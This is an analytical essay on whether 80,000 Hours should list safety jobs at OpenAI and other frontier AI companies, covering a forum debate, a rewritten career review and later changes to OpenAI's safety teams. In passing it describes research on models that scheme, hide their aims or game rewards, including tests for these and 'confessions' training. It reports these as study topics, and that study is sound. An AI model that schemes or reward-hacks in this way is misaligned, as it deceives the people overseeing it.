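In its job advert *Researcher, Alignment Science*, OpenAI said its Alignment Science team aimed to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, even once the systems are too capable for people to supervise directly. But most of the six duties it listed would fit any machine learning team, including writing clean training code, running experiments to see "which changes are real improvements", and building pipelines for human data. Only one duty, designing new ways to use language models in alignment research, mentioned alignment. OpenAI wanted applicants who hoped to keep powerful AI under human control and who also wanted to "push the frontiers of what state-of-the-art language models can accomplish".

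Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that this was a capabilities job with "token lip service to alignment". He said the one duty that mentioned alignment was reassuring only if OpenAI meant something important by the word. He suspected OpenAI was using it loosely, because the company had later coined "superalignment" for a problem closer to the original meaning of "alignment". He asked Barnes how he would know if OpenAI were calling jobs "alignment" when they didn't help, and how likely this would have to be before he stopped listing them.

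The duties are weak evidence either way, because someone who tests whether a model deceives its users also writes training code and builds data pipelines. Raemon's 60% came mostly from his opinion of OpenAI, as he more or less said.

Barnes replied the same day that the duties seemed fine given the team's description. He was moving towards judging OpenAI jobs by team. He was excited for people to join the Alignment Science team, and also thought it good for people to work on Preparedness, which OpenAI had set up to track and prepare for catastrophic risks from its models. He found Safety Systems harder to judge. He definitely wanted people working on some of its problems, such as finding unknown kinds of harm. But he saw an extra risk that its safety work would blend into product work, and thought 80,000 Hours might need to list fewer of its jobs.

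He didn't feel confident giving a probability. He thought the disagreement came down to his "not expecting the above team descriptions to be straightforward lies". The teams might be short of resources, but his impression was that they would keep working on their stated goals. He added that 80,000 Hours had always left out some OpenAI jobs that sounded safety-related, because staff weren't confident that they were.

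So a safety label was not enough to get a job onto the board. But Barnes gave no example of a job that staff had rejected, and readers couldn't tell whether staff had relied on outside evidence or just found the adverts unconvincing. If the adverts were the reason, OpenAI could have got the same jobs listed by describing them better. Barnes also didn't mention talking to anyone on the teams he was defending.

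Raemon answered that Barnes seemed to basically trust what OpenAI said about its jobs, even though the company's broken promise of computing power showed that its written statements weren't very reliable. He argued that 80,000 Hours has to form its own opinion of whether a job makes sense when the employer may be doing great harm. The criticism is mostly fair for this vacancy. Barnes had thought about how the teams might fall short, but the only evidence he offered that they were doing safety work was OpenAI's account of them.

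### Misleading descriptions that are not lies

Even if Barnes was right that OpenAI wasn't lying, its descriptions could still be misleading. Raemon told him to also consider ambiguous wording, self-deception and simple mistakes.

OpenAI would be lying outright if it said that a team works on catastrophic risk when its managers knew that it didn't. Barnes had good reason to think this unlikely, because a new recruit would find out within weeks and could tell people. But the non-disparagement agreements had made that check weaker than it looked.

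Ambiguous wording is easier to get away with. A model that "follows human intent" might be one that books the flight a customer asked for, or one that doesn't secretly work against the people overseeing it. A team that worked only on the first kind of model could still truthfully describe its goal in those words. Raemon thought OpenAI already defined alignment in a way that was "pretty much synonymous with short-term capabilities".

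Self-deceived researchers believe that their work on today's products will help control much more capable systems later, partly because their salaries and shares make this comfortable to believe. Researchers can also be honest with themselves and still be wrong. Their methods may fail on stronger models, or do too little good to make up for the harm of helping the company. In that case nobody has misdescribed anything, but 80,000 Hours would still be wrong to call the job high impact.

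Raemon did not think it was crazy to practise alignment on current systems to prepare for later ones. People he respected endorsed that plan and had defended it as OpenAI's approach, though most of them had since left the company. But he thought outsiders could hardly tell whether a team was carrying out the plan well, overestimating how much it was learning, or saying "alignment" for better publicity, and any of these kinds of team could have written the Alignment Science advert.

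The term safetywashing best fits work that is labelled as safety for publicity, but a team that has fooled itself can have the same effect. Raemon thought safetywashing damaged both the field's understanding of AI safety and the judgement of the people who take the jobs. In his view, they get some experience but also learn a distorted idea of safety research and become worse at it. If he is right, a mislabelled safety job can't be defended as career capital either.

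Other commenters thought 80,000 Hours was too trusting of companies in general. D0TheMath complained that it presented itself as an authority on choosing jobs without doing "the necessary homework". Rebecca said that its podcast now sent guests all the questions in advance and let them remove answers they regretted, so a company's publicity staff could shape what its researchers said. The commenter calebp still thought it valuable for OpenAI employees to discuss their views in public with a good interviewer. If Rebecca described the policy correctly, the interviews are useful for learning what a company's researchers think, but are poor evidence of how the company treats them.

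Raemon's side overreached once, when he listed OpenAI's removal of restrictions on military use of its models among his reasons for distrusting the company. Habryka, who distrusted OpenAI at least as much, objected that it had never really promised anyone not to work with militaries. He said it had let more people use its product, much as LessWrong might stop blocking a web crawler. He thought calling this a broken promise made it harder to hold OpenAI to the promises it had made. Raemon found this plausible and marked the passage as one he might no longer endorse.

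Habryka's distinction matters for job descriptions too. The Superalignment team could plan its research around OpenAI's pledge of computing power, and OpenAI wronged the team by not delivering it. OpenAI promises very little in a paragraph on its careers page, and could rewrite it next month without breaking its word. An honest job description can therefore still be a poor guide to what an applicant will be doing two years later.

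### How much a label should change anyone's mind

The name of a job is weak evidence that it is a genuine safety job. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that of 100 vacancies that might be safety jobs, 40 are genuine and 60 are product work. Suppose also that OpenAI calls 95% of the genuine ones "alignment", along with 80% of the others, because the word attracts good applicants. Then 38 genuine jobs and 48 others carry the label, so seeing it raises the probability that a job is genuine only from 40% to about 44% (38 out of 86).

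Now suppose that 80% of genuine jobs are on teams that published relevant safety research in the past year, and only 20% of the others are. Then 32 genuine jobs and 12 others are on such teams, so finding this research should raise the same reader's belief to about 73%. The table also includes a more trusting reader, who starts at 80%.

| What the reader learns | Starting from 40% | Starting from 80% |
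|---|---|---|
| OpenAI calls the job "alignment" | 44% | 83% |
| The team published relevant research | 73% | 94% |
| The team published none | 14% | 50% |

The 40% matches the chance that Raemon's estimate implied of the job being genuine. He had already read the advert when he gave that estimate, so the label shouldn't change it further. The label hardly changes the trusting reader's view either. Two people who disagree about OpenAI will still disagree after reading its careers page, whereas a year without research would make even the trusting reader doubtful.

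The result for published research depends heavily on the assumption that 20% of the unhelpful jobs are on teams with papers that look relevant. That is reasonable if those teams are cynical and don't bother with research, but sincere, mistaken teams publish too. If the figure were 60%, finding a paper would raise the probability that a job is helpful from 40% to only 47%. Somebody at 80,000 Hours would have to read the papers and judge whether they bear on catastrophic risk, which takes much longer than the one minute that staff normally spend on a vacancy.

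Raemon had also asked what probability would make Barnes stop listing a job. The answer depends on how much good a genuine job does compared with the harm a mislabelled one does. If the two are equal, listing the job does more good than harm only when the chance that it is genuine is above 50%. If that chance is 40%, the good must be more than one and a half times the harm. So Raemon's 60% chance that the job was mislabelled would not by itself have required 80,000 Hours to remove the vacancy, even if Barnes had accepted it.

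### Barnes's two tests

Barnes named two things that would count against listing a team's jobs, rather than giving a probability. The first was the team not publishing relevant safety research "within something like a year", and the second was OpenAI changing the team's stated goal to focus less on safety. He also said he would reconsider Alignment Science if its research didn't match its description.

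Barnes deserves credit for saying in advance what would change his mind, and outsiders can check both things. But the test of the stated goal again relies on OpenAI's wording, so it would detect a retreat only if the company announced it. A company that was mislabelling jobs would have good reason not to change that wording. Barnes also didn't say who would check, or when.

A bigger gap in these tests is that the Superalignment team, with a recent paper and an unchanged goal, would probably have passed both in April 2024, a month before OpenAI disbanded it. Barnes could have foreseen the team's trouble only by asking whether it was getting its chips and whether its leaders meant to stay. The rewritten career review of August 2024 came closer to this by advising readers to look for signs that are hard for a company to fake.

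### The three teams up to late 2026

OpenAI was still recruiting for all three teams in 2026, so its descriptions from the two years can be compared. The 2026 descriptions come from three OpenAI job adverts: *Researcher, Alignment Science*, which has the same title as the vacancy Raemon picked out; *Data Scientist, Preparedness*; and *Technical Lead, Safety Research*.

| Team | Purpose as Barnes understood it in July 2024 | Purpose in OpenAI's 2026 adverts |
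|---|---|---|
| Alignment Science | Making AI follow human intent even when people can't directly supervise it | Training models to understand what users want, act on it safely, check what they did and report their limitations |
| Preparedness | "identifying, tracking, and preparing for catastrophic risks related to frontier AI models" | The same words |
| Safety Systems | Finding unknown harms and new ways for models to fail, and sharing lessons across the industry | Ensuring that OpenAI's best models "can be safely deployed to the real world" |

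OpenAI dropped the part of Alignment Science's goal that was most clearly about catastrophe, which concerned systems that people can't supervise. The duties in the 2026 advert still look much more like safety work than the ones Raemon complained about, though a strict reader could say that the team failed the test of its stated goal. OpenAI wanted people to build tests for scheming (a model hiding its real aims) and reward hacking (a model gaming the way it is scored), and to study how alignment methods hold up as models become more capable. OpenAI may also have moved the broader purpose into its description of the wider Alignment team, which it said in *Research Program Manager, Alignment* works to make AI systems "avoid catastrophic behavior" and stay controllable. Dropping Alignment Science from the job board over the new wording would have been a mistake.

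The team also seems to meet the standard for research. OpenAI cited its recent work on "confessions", in which researchers train a model to answer and then report honestly what was wrong with its answer, including any scheming. This is relevant to catastrophic risk because people can't correct a failure that a model conceals, but it is also useful in a product, so it doesn't settle Raemon's worry about near-term work. The advert doesn't show that the team published every year from 2024, or even that it is the same team under the same name. John Schulman, who led alignment at OpenAI, left for Anthropic a month after Barnes wrote, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

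Some changes at OpenAI fall outside Barnes's tests but could easily be mistaken for failures of them. In early 2026 the company broke up its Mission Alignment team and moved the seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That team, which promoted OpenAI's mission, was not on Barnes's list because OpenAI created it two months after his comment. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. Barnes's test covers a team's goal, not the company's, so it would not detect this change, though an applicant might well care about it.

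Safety Systems is hard to test because it is a large division with several teams, and one relevant paper from any of them would let the whole division pass. Barnes's habit of looking at its jobs one by one is therefore more useful than either test. His worry about product work also still applied. OpenAI's job listing *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* describes a team whose goal of building "safer, more capable base models" combines safety and capabilities. In September 2026, *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* advertised a job on another team, which aimed to reduce the chance of severe accidents with AI agents while keeping them effective and autonomous. The second goal is much closer to what Barnes wanted to support, though a company selling agents also needs that work for its products.

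The division's head, Johannes Heidecke, resigned in July 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) relays a Wired report that the safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, as vice-president of both research and safety. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was training and releasing models much faster, which made safety harder to coordinate than ever. He said the change would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in launch decisions. OpenAI had defended breaking up Superalignment in a similar way two years earlier. But the 2026 change also put one executive in charge of both making progress and deciding how much safety work should slow it down, which Barnes's tests would not detect.

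The Preparedness team did best on wording, but it was also the one whose existence came into doubt. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* still described it in mid-2026 as "a critical Safety Research team". In August, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff on existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same statement. The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

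TNW points out that OpenAI doesn't dispute having given different senior people responsibility for different risks, so the two accounts differ mainly over whether that still amounts to a team. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, online on 10 August, still described a Preparedness team that measured dangerous abilities and set targets for safeguards. This supports the denial a little, but a careers page can easily be a couple of weeks out of date. For the same reason, if the Financial Times was right, 80,000 Hours couldn't have learned that from the page.

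A test based on research papers also suits Preparedness badly, because much of the team's work is testing models, building safeguards and maintaining the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on handling dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a second version of the framework in April 2025. Keeping the policy up to date is part of what Barnes wanted the team to do, even though it isn't research, and he would have been wrong to drop the team for publishing too few papers.

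How well the new arrangement works matters more than its name. The case for it, according to TNW, is that a central team's warnings can be ignored. The drawback is that no single team sees all the risks together. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached the level the company calls critical, so people were still testing models and acting on the results. OpenAI had not said who decided to slow the work.

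## The rewritten review of August 2024

On 8 August 2024, 80,000 Hours released a recording of its new career review, "Should you work at a frontier AI company?", which Arden Koehler had rewritten from Hilton's 2023 text. Barnes announced the second change to OpenAI's listing note the same day.

80,000 Hours decided on the rewrite in May, before Raemon's July post, although the timing makes the review look like an answer to it. Staff explained on the EA Forum, where they posted a copy of the review on 30 August, that 80,000 Hours had become more worried about the companies and wanted to explain why it still thought some people should work there. On its website and in *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024), 80,000 Hours said only that the update reflected "more recent developments and thinking".

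### What changed since 2023

| | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Should you work at a leading AI lab?" | "Should you work at a frontier AI company?" |
| Recommendation | "It's complicated"; some roles may be "very harmful for some people" | "It's complicated"; some roles may be "extremely harmful" |
| Main advantage | Many roles could reduce risks from AI | Some roles could |
| Last advantage | A chance to shape the company's governance, security and standards | High pay and prestige |
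| Disadvantages, in order | Hard to get in; may help build harmful systems; stressful | May help build or speed up harmful systems; incentives may distort judgement; stressful |
| Companies | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with no preference among them | Adds Meta as a leader and Mistral and xAI as contenders, and compares the leaders |
| Non-safety jobs | Avoid certain ones unless you feel "awesome" about the company | Avoid the vast majority unless you do |
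| Alternatives | Mainly a doctorate, start-ups and large technology firms | Government institutes, think tanks, nonprofits, university groups, and AI companies away from the frontier |

The recommendation barely changed, but the rest of the advice became much more cautious. The first disadvantage Hilton had listed was the difficulty of getting hired, which might make an application fail but isn't a reason to turn down an offer. Koehler put the risk of contributing to a catastrophe first. She also dropped Hilton's view that many junior capabilities jobs would do no harm, and his guess that it was good for 80,000 Hours to sometimes recommend jobs that could harmfully advance capabilities. She called the argument that most jobs at these companies speed up the arrival of dangerous systems "very powerful".

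Koehler kept the career-capital argument, though. She still thought what beginners learn can matter more than the work they do, and that for many people these companies offer some of the best career capital for AI safety. But she gave more attention to the drawbacks. A government or an independent testing organisation might distrust a former employee, especially one who still owns shares. Pay that rises with time at the company can also keep people in a job after they think they should leave.

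Koehler worried less than Mowshowitz about people changing their minds. She thought a complete reversal was unlikely because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Mowshowitz had said that spending years building career capital changes a person, and that it is unrealistic to expect to leave unchanged after three years. Koehler's reassurance covers only a complete reversal. An employee could still believe that AI is dangerous but gradually come to trust the company's plan for it, and that would be enough to stop them leaving.

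### Which critics it answered

In 2023, a commenter had asked 80,000 Hours to be more opinionated about which company to join. Koehler partly did this. She wrote that it seems "much better" to work for a company that acknowledges the risks and has teams addressing them, which counted against Meta. She described the fight over Altman's dismissal and the Superalignment resignations as reasons to doubt OpenAI. She also reported scores from AI Lab Watch, a website that rates companies' public behaviour on safety, which in the summer of 2024 put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third.

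Koehler gave Mowshowitz much of what he had asked for by advising people who need experience to work at companies that build AI products without advancing the frontier. She leaves room for non-safety jobs mainly at a company responsible enough that helping it succeed would itself be good. This is a big change from February, when Hilton's main defence of these jobs was that they taught people a lot. Under the new advice, an engineer who wants to learn at a company she distrusts should first try hard to learn somewhere else.

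Remmelt had attacked Hilton's guess that many of the top companies would lobby for measures to reduce existential risk. Koehler left the guess out of the review and warned in a footnote that policy staff at these companies are helping to write rules for their own employer and its competitors. But she credited AI companies with an important part in the American executive order on safe AI. In its announcement that month, 80,000 Hours moved AI governance above technical safety research in its ranking of careers, partly because it saw "clear efforts from the industry to push back" against policies that would reduce risk. The review doesn't mention this resistance, which applicants for policy jobs need to know about.

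Koehler did not accept Remmelt's wider view that even safety research inside the companies does net harm. She guessed that much alignment research reduces risk on balance, though she admitted that people disagree strongly about which research does. She also mentioned, without endorsing, the view that nobody should speed up AI until there is a plan to make it safe, and she linked to arguments for a pause. The new review dropped the old claim that OpenAI seemed inclined towards safety, which Raemon had objected to. But Koehler did not tell readers to avoid the company, and someone reading the review could still reasonably apply there for a safety job.

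### The role, the company and the person

Koehler gives applicants three things to examine. The role comes first, and she names four kinds that aim directly at catastrophic risk:

- technical safety research and engineering
- some governance research and advocacy
- writing and carrying out the company's policies for releasing models safely
- information security, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft

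She thinks these jobs can do good even at a harmful company because they target particular problems: no alignment method clearly works on much more powerful systems, policies may fail to contain the risks, and thieves may steal the models. She expects nearly every other job, including those in design, human resources and operations, mainly to help the company succeed. In a footnote, she makes an exception for jobs such as an operations post that helps a safety team work with the rest of the company. Such a job might have the same title as one she advises against, so an applicant would have to ask about the actual work.

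How much the company matters depends on the role. Koehler guesses that securing powerful systems does good no matter how irresponsible the company is, whereas the value of a communications job depends heavily on the company's direction. On this view, a bad company should not automatically rule out a job. She also expects commercial pressure to make the companies behave more alike, so a company that is clearly the most careful today may not remain so throughout an employee's time there.

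The rewritten review also describes a different kind of suitable applicant. Hilton wanted pragmatic people who were comfortable making quick, morally ambiguous decisions, while Koehler wants vigilant people who question the effects of their work, which is close to the opposite temperament. Her standard is gentler in one respect. Hilton wrote that people more sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure should probably not work at these companies, while Koehler says only that people less sensitive than average will fit better. This is odd because her review is otherwise more worried about those pressures.

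### Work that speeds up AI

Koehler's rule of thumb is "don't do work where a primary effect is to accelerate progress to transformative AI". She finds it "pretty reasonable" as long as nobody has worked out how to build such AI safely.

The rule is stricter than it looks, because a job can have more than one primary effect. If an alignment method makes a model much safer and also much easier to sell, developing it could break the rule. Koehler therefore allows exceptions where the reduction in risk probably outweighs the increase. That depends on the particular research, how widely the company shares it, and how responsible the company is.

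She also grants that faster progress might sometimes reduce risk, by avoiding a hardware overhang or by helping an unusually responsible company, if there is one, stay ahead of careless ones.

Koehler gives four replies to the replaceability argument:

1. The company chose this applicant over the next one, which suggests that the applicant would do the harmful work better.
2. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talented people, so another good applicant means more work gets done.
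3. Replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor.
4. If the work is harmful, there is a strong common-sense moral case against doing it oneself, even if it would get done either way.

The first two replies rest on different assumptions about hiring. Suppose an engineer would do 20% more work than the runner-up. If the company has one fixed post, she adds a fifth of what the runner-up would have done. If the company would hire the runner-up either way, she adds all of her own work, which is six times as much. Koehler's evidence about pay and hiring suggests that hiring is often closer to the second case. Even with a fixed post, the runner-up may join another frontier company, so the engineer may add more than a fifth.

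Her third reply is weaker. A factor can be hard to estimate and still be large, and she used evidence about hiring to estimate this one in her second reply. The moral reply works only on people who already believe that the job does harm overall. Someone who thinks the benefits later in their career outweigh the harm doesn't believe that.

JackM, commenting on the EA Forum copy, thought the argument deserved more discussion. He accepted that a better engineer would speed up progress more, but suggested that a safety-conscious engineer might also build the system more safely, cooperate with the safety team and raise concerns with managers. If those effects outweighed the faster progress, people worried about AI should apply even for jobs that accelerate it, and perhaps prefer OpenAI to a more reliable company such as Anthropic, since OpenAI would need them more.

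That would reverse the company test. It could be true of a senior engineer who decides which safeguards go into a model, but Koehler says influencing a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. The company benefits from a junior employee's extra work every day, but the employee's concerns matter only if a manager acts on them.

### Checking the company and staying independent

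Managers and colleagues will be keen to tell an applicant how much good their work does. Koehler expects most of them to be honest, but points out that people who believe in the company's decisions are more likely to work there. Asking many employees therefore helps less than it seems to, because people who thought the company's plans were bad may have left or never joined. She tells applicants to look for "credible signs" of those plans, such as large expenditures, corporate deals and other costly investments.

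Evidence that a company takes safety seriously is more useful when it requires a sacrifice, because a careless company is less willing to make one. Any company can publish a page about safety, but giving a safety team thousands of chips leaves fewer for products. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team was easy to mistake for such a sacrifice, but it would have become one only when the team got the chips. Outsiders rarely see how a company divides its computing power, so the best evidence may be the hardest to get. Someone with a job offer can at least ask the safety team how much computing power it received last quarter, who has left, and whether the company has ever delayed a launch because of the team's work.

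Big spending also shows only what a company is serious about, which may not be safety. An expensive data centre, for example, is strong evidence that the company intends to train larger models. To judge how cautious a company is, applicants have to look for sacrifices that a company aiming only for speed would not make.

Koehler's main advice to people who have joined a company is to stay in close contact with others who want to reduce catastrophic risks. She suggests that researchers spend some of their working time with a safety group, and warns against a social life in which everyone's income depends on the company's success. Friends outside the company can notice a change that seems normal to people inside it, if the employee is free to tell them enough about the job.

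She also wants employees to notice when the job changes. 80,000 Hours had heard of companies that, during the application process, suggested other roles to people who had applied for risk-reducing jobs. An applicant who has spent months preparing may find it hard to refuse, and can end up in a job they would never have applied for. Deciding beforehand which roles to turn down, and telling a friend, would help.

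Being ready to quit requires money as well as willpower. Koehler tells employees to keep financial resources outside the company, though she expects their pay will probably include a stake in it. She drops Hilton's figure of six to twelve months' savings, which was useful because people could check whether they had met it. On the forum, a commenter called leillustrations proposed another concrete safeguard, donating at least the difference between the frontier salary and what a safety job elsewhere would pay. An employee who does this can't be staying for the extra money while telling themselves they are staying for the good of the world, but prestige and interesting work may still attract them.

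### Three applicants

Suppose a security engineer distrusts a company's leaders but gets an offer to protect its model weights. The role is easy to justify, since theft could give even less careful people a dangerous model, and only people with access to the systems that hold the weights can protect them. Her distrust of the leaders matters less than in most jobs, but it matters more if they later ask her to hunt for employees who talk to journalists or regulators, because she would then be protecting the company from scrutiny. She should probably accept if she can afford to leave and knows which tasks she would refuse.

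Yonatan Cale, commenting on the new review, warned that a team's name doesn't show whether its work mostly advances capabilities, so people should check the specific project. He wanted researchers to keep results that advance capabilities private, especially from frontier companies. An alignment researcher has a harder choice if his method makes models more honest and customers prefer honest models.

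Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the useful question is how much a project advances capabilities relative to safety. He cares a lot about preventing deception, and noted that users want honest models too. All the useful safety work he could think of advanced capabilities at least a little. He also thought that keeping safety methods secret would fail, because companies have to use the methods for them to matter, and researchers learn from seeing them used. Nanda works at one of these companies, but his argument doesn't depend on trusting them, since a method can't make models safer unless a developer adopts it.

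The earlier illustrative figure of 300 safety researchers gives a rough sense of his ratio. If the method brings transformative AI forward by one day, those researchers lose 300 days between them, or about ten months of one person's work, so the method has to save the field more than that. A way to detect a model that hides its aims might save several researchers years of work, while a method that just makes a chatbot better at following instructions might save them very little. The company test matters here because the company decides whether to use the method to find dangerous behaviour or only to improve the product. I think he should take the job if the project addresses a serious failure and other safety researchers will be able to use what he learns.

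A communications manager has the weakest case of the three. Koehler lists communications among the jobs to steer clear of unless the applicant feels "awesome" about the company as a force for good. Better publicity brings in customers, investors and recruits, and the manager can learn to write press releases almost anywhere. Someone who spends every day presenting the company favourably will also find it hard to keep the scepticism Koehler wants. A job publicising the safety team's warnings would be different, if the company really let the team give them. Otherwise the manager should decline, even if she would be excellent at the job.

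### Whether later training matters less

Koehler qualified her warning about capabilities work by saying that some kinds speed up AI less than others. Developers first train a language model to predict text from an enormous collection (pre-training), then shape its behaviour with examples, human ratings or rewards (post-training). She thought that building larger models with more data and computing power probably accelerated transformative AI the most, and that better designs, algorithms and data might also contribute substantially. She wrote that people generally see work after training, "such as fine-tuning and creating applications", as less likely to contribute directly.

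She reasoned that scale, data and algorithms would have more effect on the quality of the next generation of models. Tuning this year's model improves a product that next year's model will replace, but a better way to train large models improves every model that follows.

This was already more cautious than the 2023 review, in which 80,000 Hours suggested that a lot of work making models more useful probably didn't increase the danger. Koehler conceded that improvements after training make better products, which attract investment that can pay for faster fundamental progress. But her example of alignment work that arguably sped up the field was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers also apply after pre-training, and this suggests that post-training work can have a large effect.

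The evidence against the distinction grew quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. OpenAI reported that o1 kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think.

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek provided a cleaner comparison by reporting results for the same base model before and after reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had not made the base model larger or given it human solutions to copy. It later said that the computing needed to turn the base model into its finished reasoning model, R1, cost about $294,000, compared with more than $5 million for training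 the base model. That July, xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training, so by then the work after pre-training could itself involve an enormous increase in computing power.

Some evidence also supports Koehler. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models with models that had also been trained with reinforcement learning, giving them many attempts at each problem. The models with reinforcement learning did better with only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with enough attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made models more likely to find answers they could already find. If so, pre-training still limits what later training can achieve, at least with the methods tested.

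But reliability is a large part of what makes a system powerful. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 12% of such tasks, while one that is right 99% of the time finishes about 82%. If post-training makes that difference, it can turn a model that needs constant checking into one that does useful work alone, including work on building the next model. It can also produce worked solutions for training later models, so its benefits can carry over to them.

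The results on mathematics don't show that all post-training work is equally important. Someone who adapts a finished model to summarise hospital letters probably still does little to bring transformative AI closer. Koehler mistakenly put that person in the same category as someone who improves a model's general reasoning. Rather than rely on the stage at which the work happens, an applicant should ask whether it will make models better at a wide range of difficult tasks and whether the company can reuse it in later models.

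This matters most for engineers who want to learn at a frontier company while doing little harm. The review could lead them to conclude that a post-training team is a fairly safe choice, when it may be one of the teams advancing the frontier most. Koehler does tell readers to avoid jobs focused on making more powerful models, which should include jobs on reasoning teams, but her examples are scaling, model design, optimisers and hardware. The change makes the team's name even less informative for alignment researchers, because they often use the same training methods as people trying to make models more capable.

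The passage was still on the website in September 2026. By then 80,000 Hours had edited the review to update the names of two government institutes and add OpenAI's legal struggle over nonprofit control to its list of concerns, but had not corrected the account of post-training.

### Reception on the EA Forum

The forum copy drew 15 comments, none from 80,000 Hours, whereas Hilton had answered commenters in 2023. Cale quoted at length from Mowshowitz's attack on the earlier guidelines. By then the attack was partly out of date, because Koehler had told readers to avoid most of the jobs Mowshowitz objected to.

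The most popular comment scored 57 points, as many as the review itself. Its writer, yanni kyriacos, was working at News Corporation at 23 when he reported a manager who was bullying staff and falsifying financial figures. Colleagues wouldn't support him at first, though many came forward once the company sent the manager home and began investigating. The company fired her, and he quit immediately afterwards. He called it the hardest thing he had ever done, and warned young people not to assume they were the right ones to change a company from inside.

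Another commenter, huw, had represented about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute at a software company. Afterwards he faced intimidating meetings about trivial comments and heard there was no budget to promote him. He couldn't prove this was retaliation, but it made him keep quiet from then on. He thought working for change from inside required a strong will and had to be one of a person's main reasons for joining.

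Koehler had called such influence a possible "bonus" for people who planned to do good in other ways. If huw is right, people who see it as a bonus will rarely follow through, so most applicants should count its value as close to zero. Neither story is about an AI company, and two people who volunteered their stories in a comment thread are not a fair sample of employees who speak up. But both men got some of what they wanted from their employers, and both still said the experience had been very hard on them.

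NickLaing welcomed the review and thought resistance to social pressure might be the most important quality for anyone considering these jobs. Pivocajs accepted everything in the summary but feared readers would take it to mean that smart, moral people could safely join, since most would assume bad incentives affected only others. He suggested adding "err on the side of not joining", or saying that 80,000 Hours wouldn't recommend these jobs to 95% of the people who could get them, with the 95% as a placeholder. Either wording would have given undecided readers a default, but in September 2026 the recommendation was still "it's complicated".

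## Whether safety staff inside the companies do good: the argument in 2025 and 2026

Koehler had advised most readers to avoid jobs that mainly help a frontier AI company succeed. She still recommended safety jobs at these companies, but Remmelt thought those did net harm too. In 2025, three people who had taken jobs at the companies discussed the safety jobs at length, and 80,000 Hours now links to all three discussions at the end of its review.

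Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic in early 2025. He advises the company on preparing for more advanced AI, and much of his work concerns its responsible scaling policy, which sets out what protections Anthropic should have once its models reach certain abilities. Wiblin recorded the 80,000 Hours episode *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* in July 2025, and it came out that October.

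A few days later, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was making a similar move after nearly seven years at the same grantmaker. He was going to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. 80,000 Hours lists the essay under the grantmaker's new name, as "Leaving Coefficient Giving, going to Anthropic".

The third is Neel Nanda, the subject of 80,000 Hours' *Neel Nanda on leading a Google DeepMind team at 26* (September 2025). He worked at Anthropic before leading a DeepMind team that studies how models work internally, and he has mentored about 50 researchers, seven of whom now work at major AI companies. He attributes his success mostly to luck, and partly to making lucky opportunities more likely by writing publicly and contacting researchers he admired. His career shows how much one safety researcher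 at a company can do, but it is a poor guide to what most recruits will achieve, because few people lead a team at 26.

### Why Karnofsky and Carlsmith joined

Karnofsky thinks some ways to reduce risk are open only to a company whose models compete with the best. He is most excited about taking a rough safety idea and making it cheap enough for rivals to adopt or governments to require. Inside a company he can try the idea, discover "100 different ways in which it breaks", and fix them. A company with a good safety record may also attract better recruits, which pushes its rivals to improve. It can also tell the public how its models behave, which helps even if no rival copies anything.

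The first route gives an individual employee the clearest task, but it is hard to tell whether it has worked. Karnofsky's example of a measure that spread across the industry is reinforcement learning from human feedback, but he grants that some people see it as a commercial innovation that did little for safety. Companies copy what improves their products, so they might have developed a profitable method without any safety staff, and they may not copy an unprofitable one at all.

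Karnofsky compares this work with campaigns for cage-free eggs. Open Philanthropy funded advocates who asked food companies to buy only cage-free eggs, and companies agreed far more readily than governments passed laws. He estimates that companies have kept about 50% of their pledges, maybe more. The comparison supports his view that easy, partial improvements are worth having. It is weaker support for taking a job inside a company, because the campaigners who won those pledges worked from outside. Karnofsky answers that in AI, more of the work is finding out what to ask for, and that a company is a good place to do it.

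Wiblin objected that the most reckless company might determine the outcome however careful Anthropic is. Karnofsky replied that safety measures would help if several leading companies adopted them, even if some others did nothing. He compared this with crime, which rarely brings down a society when most people and resources are on the side of the law. The comparison is weaker for biological weapons, where a small group might do enormous damage, and for a company that suddenly gets far ahead of the others. He accepted that either could happen but didn't expect it by default.

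Karnofsky also rejects the charge that taking part in the race is wrong in itself. He thinks people who make this charge see the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would like to go slowly but goes fast for fear of the others. He thinks many of the companies don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the danger or don't care about it. If everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, he would expect "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down". He would welcome the delay, but thinks the world would be worse off overall.

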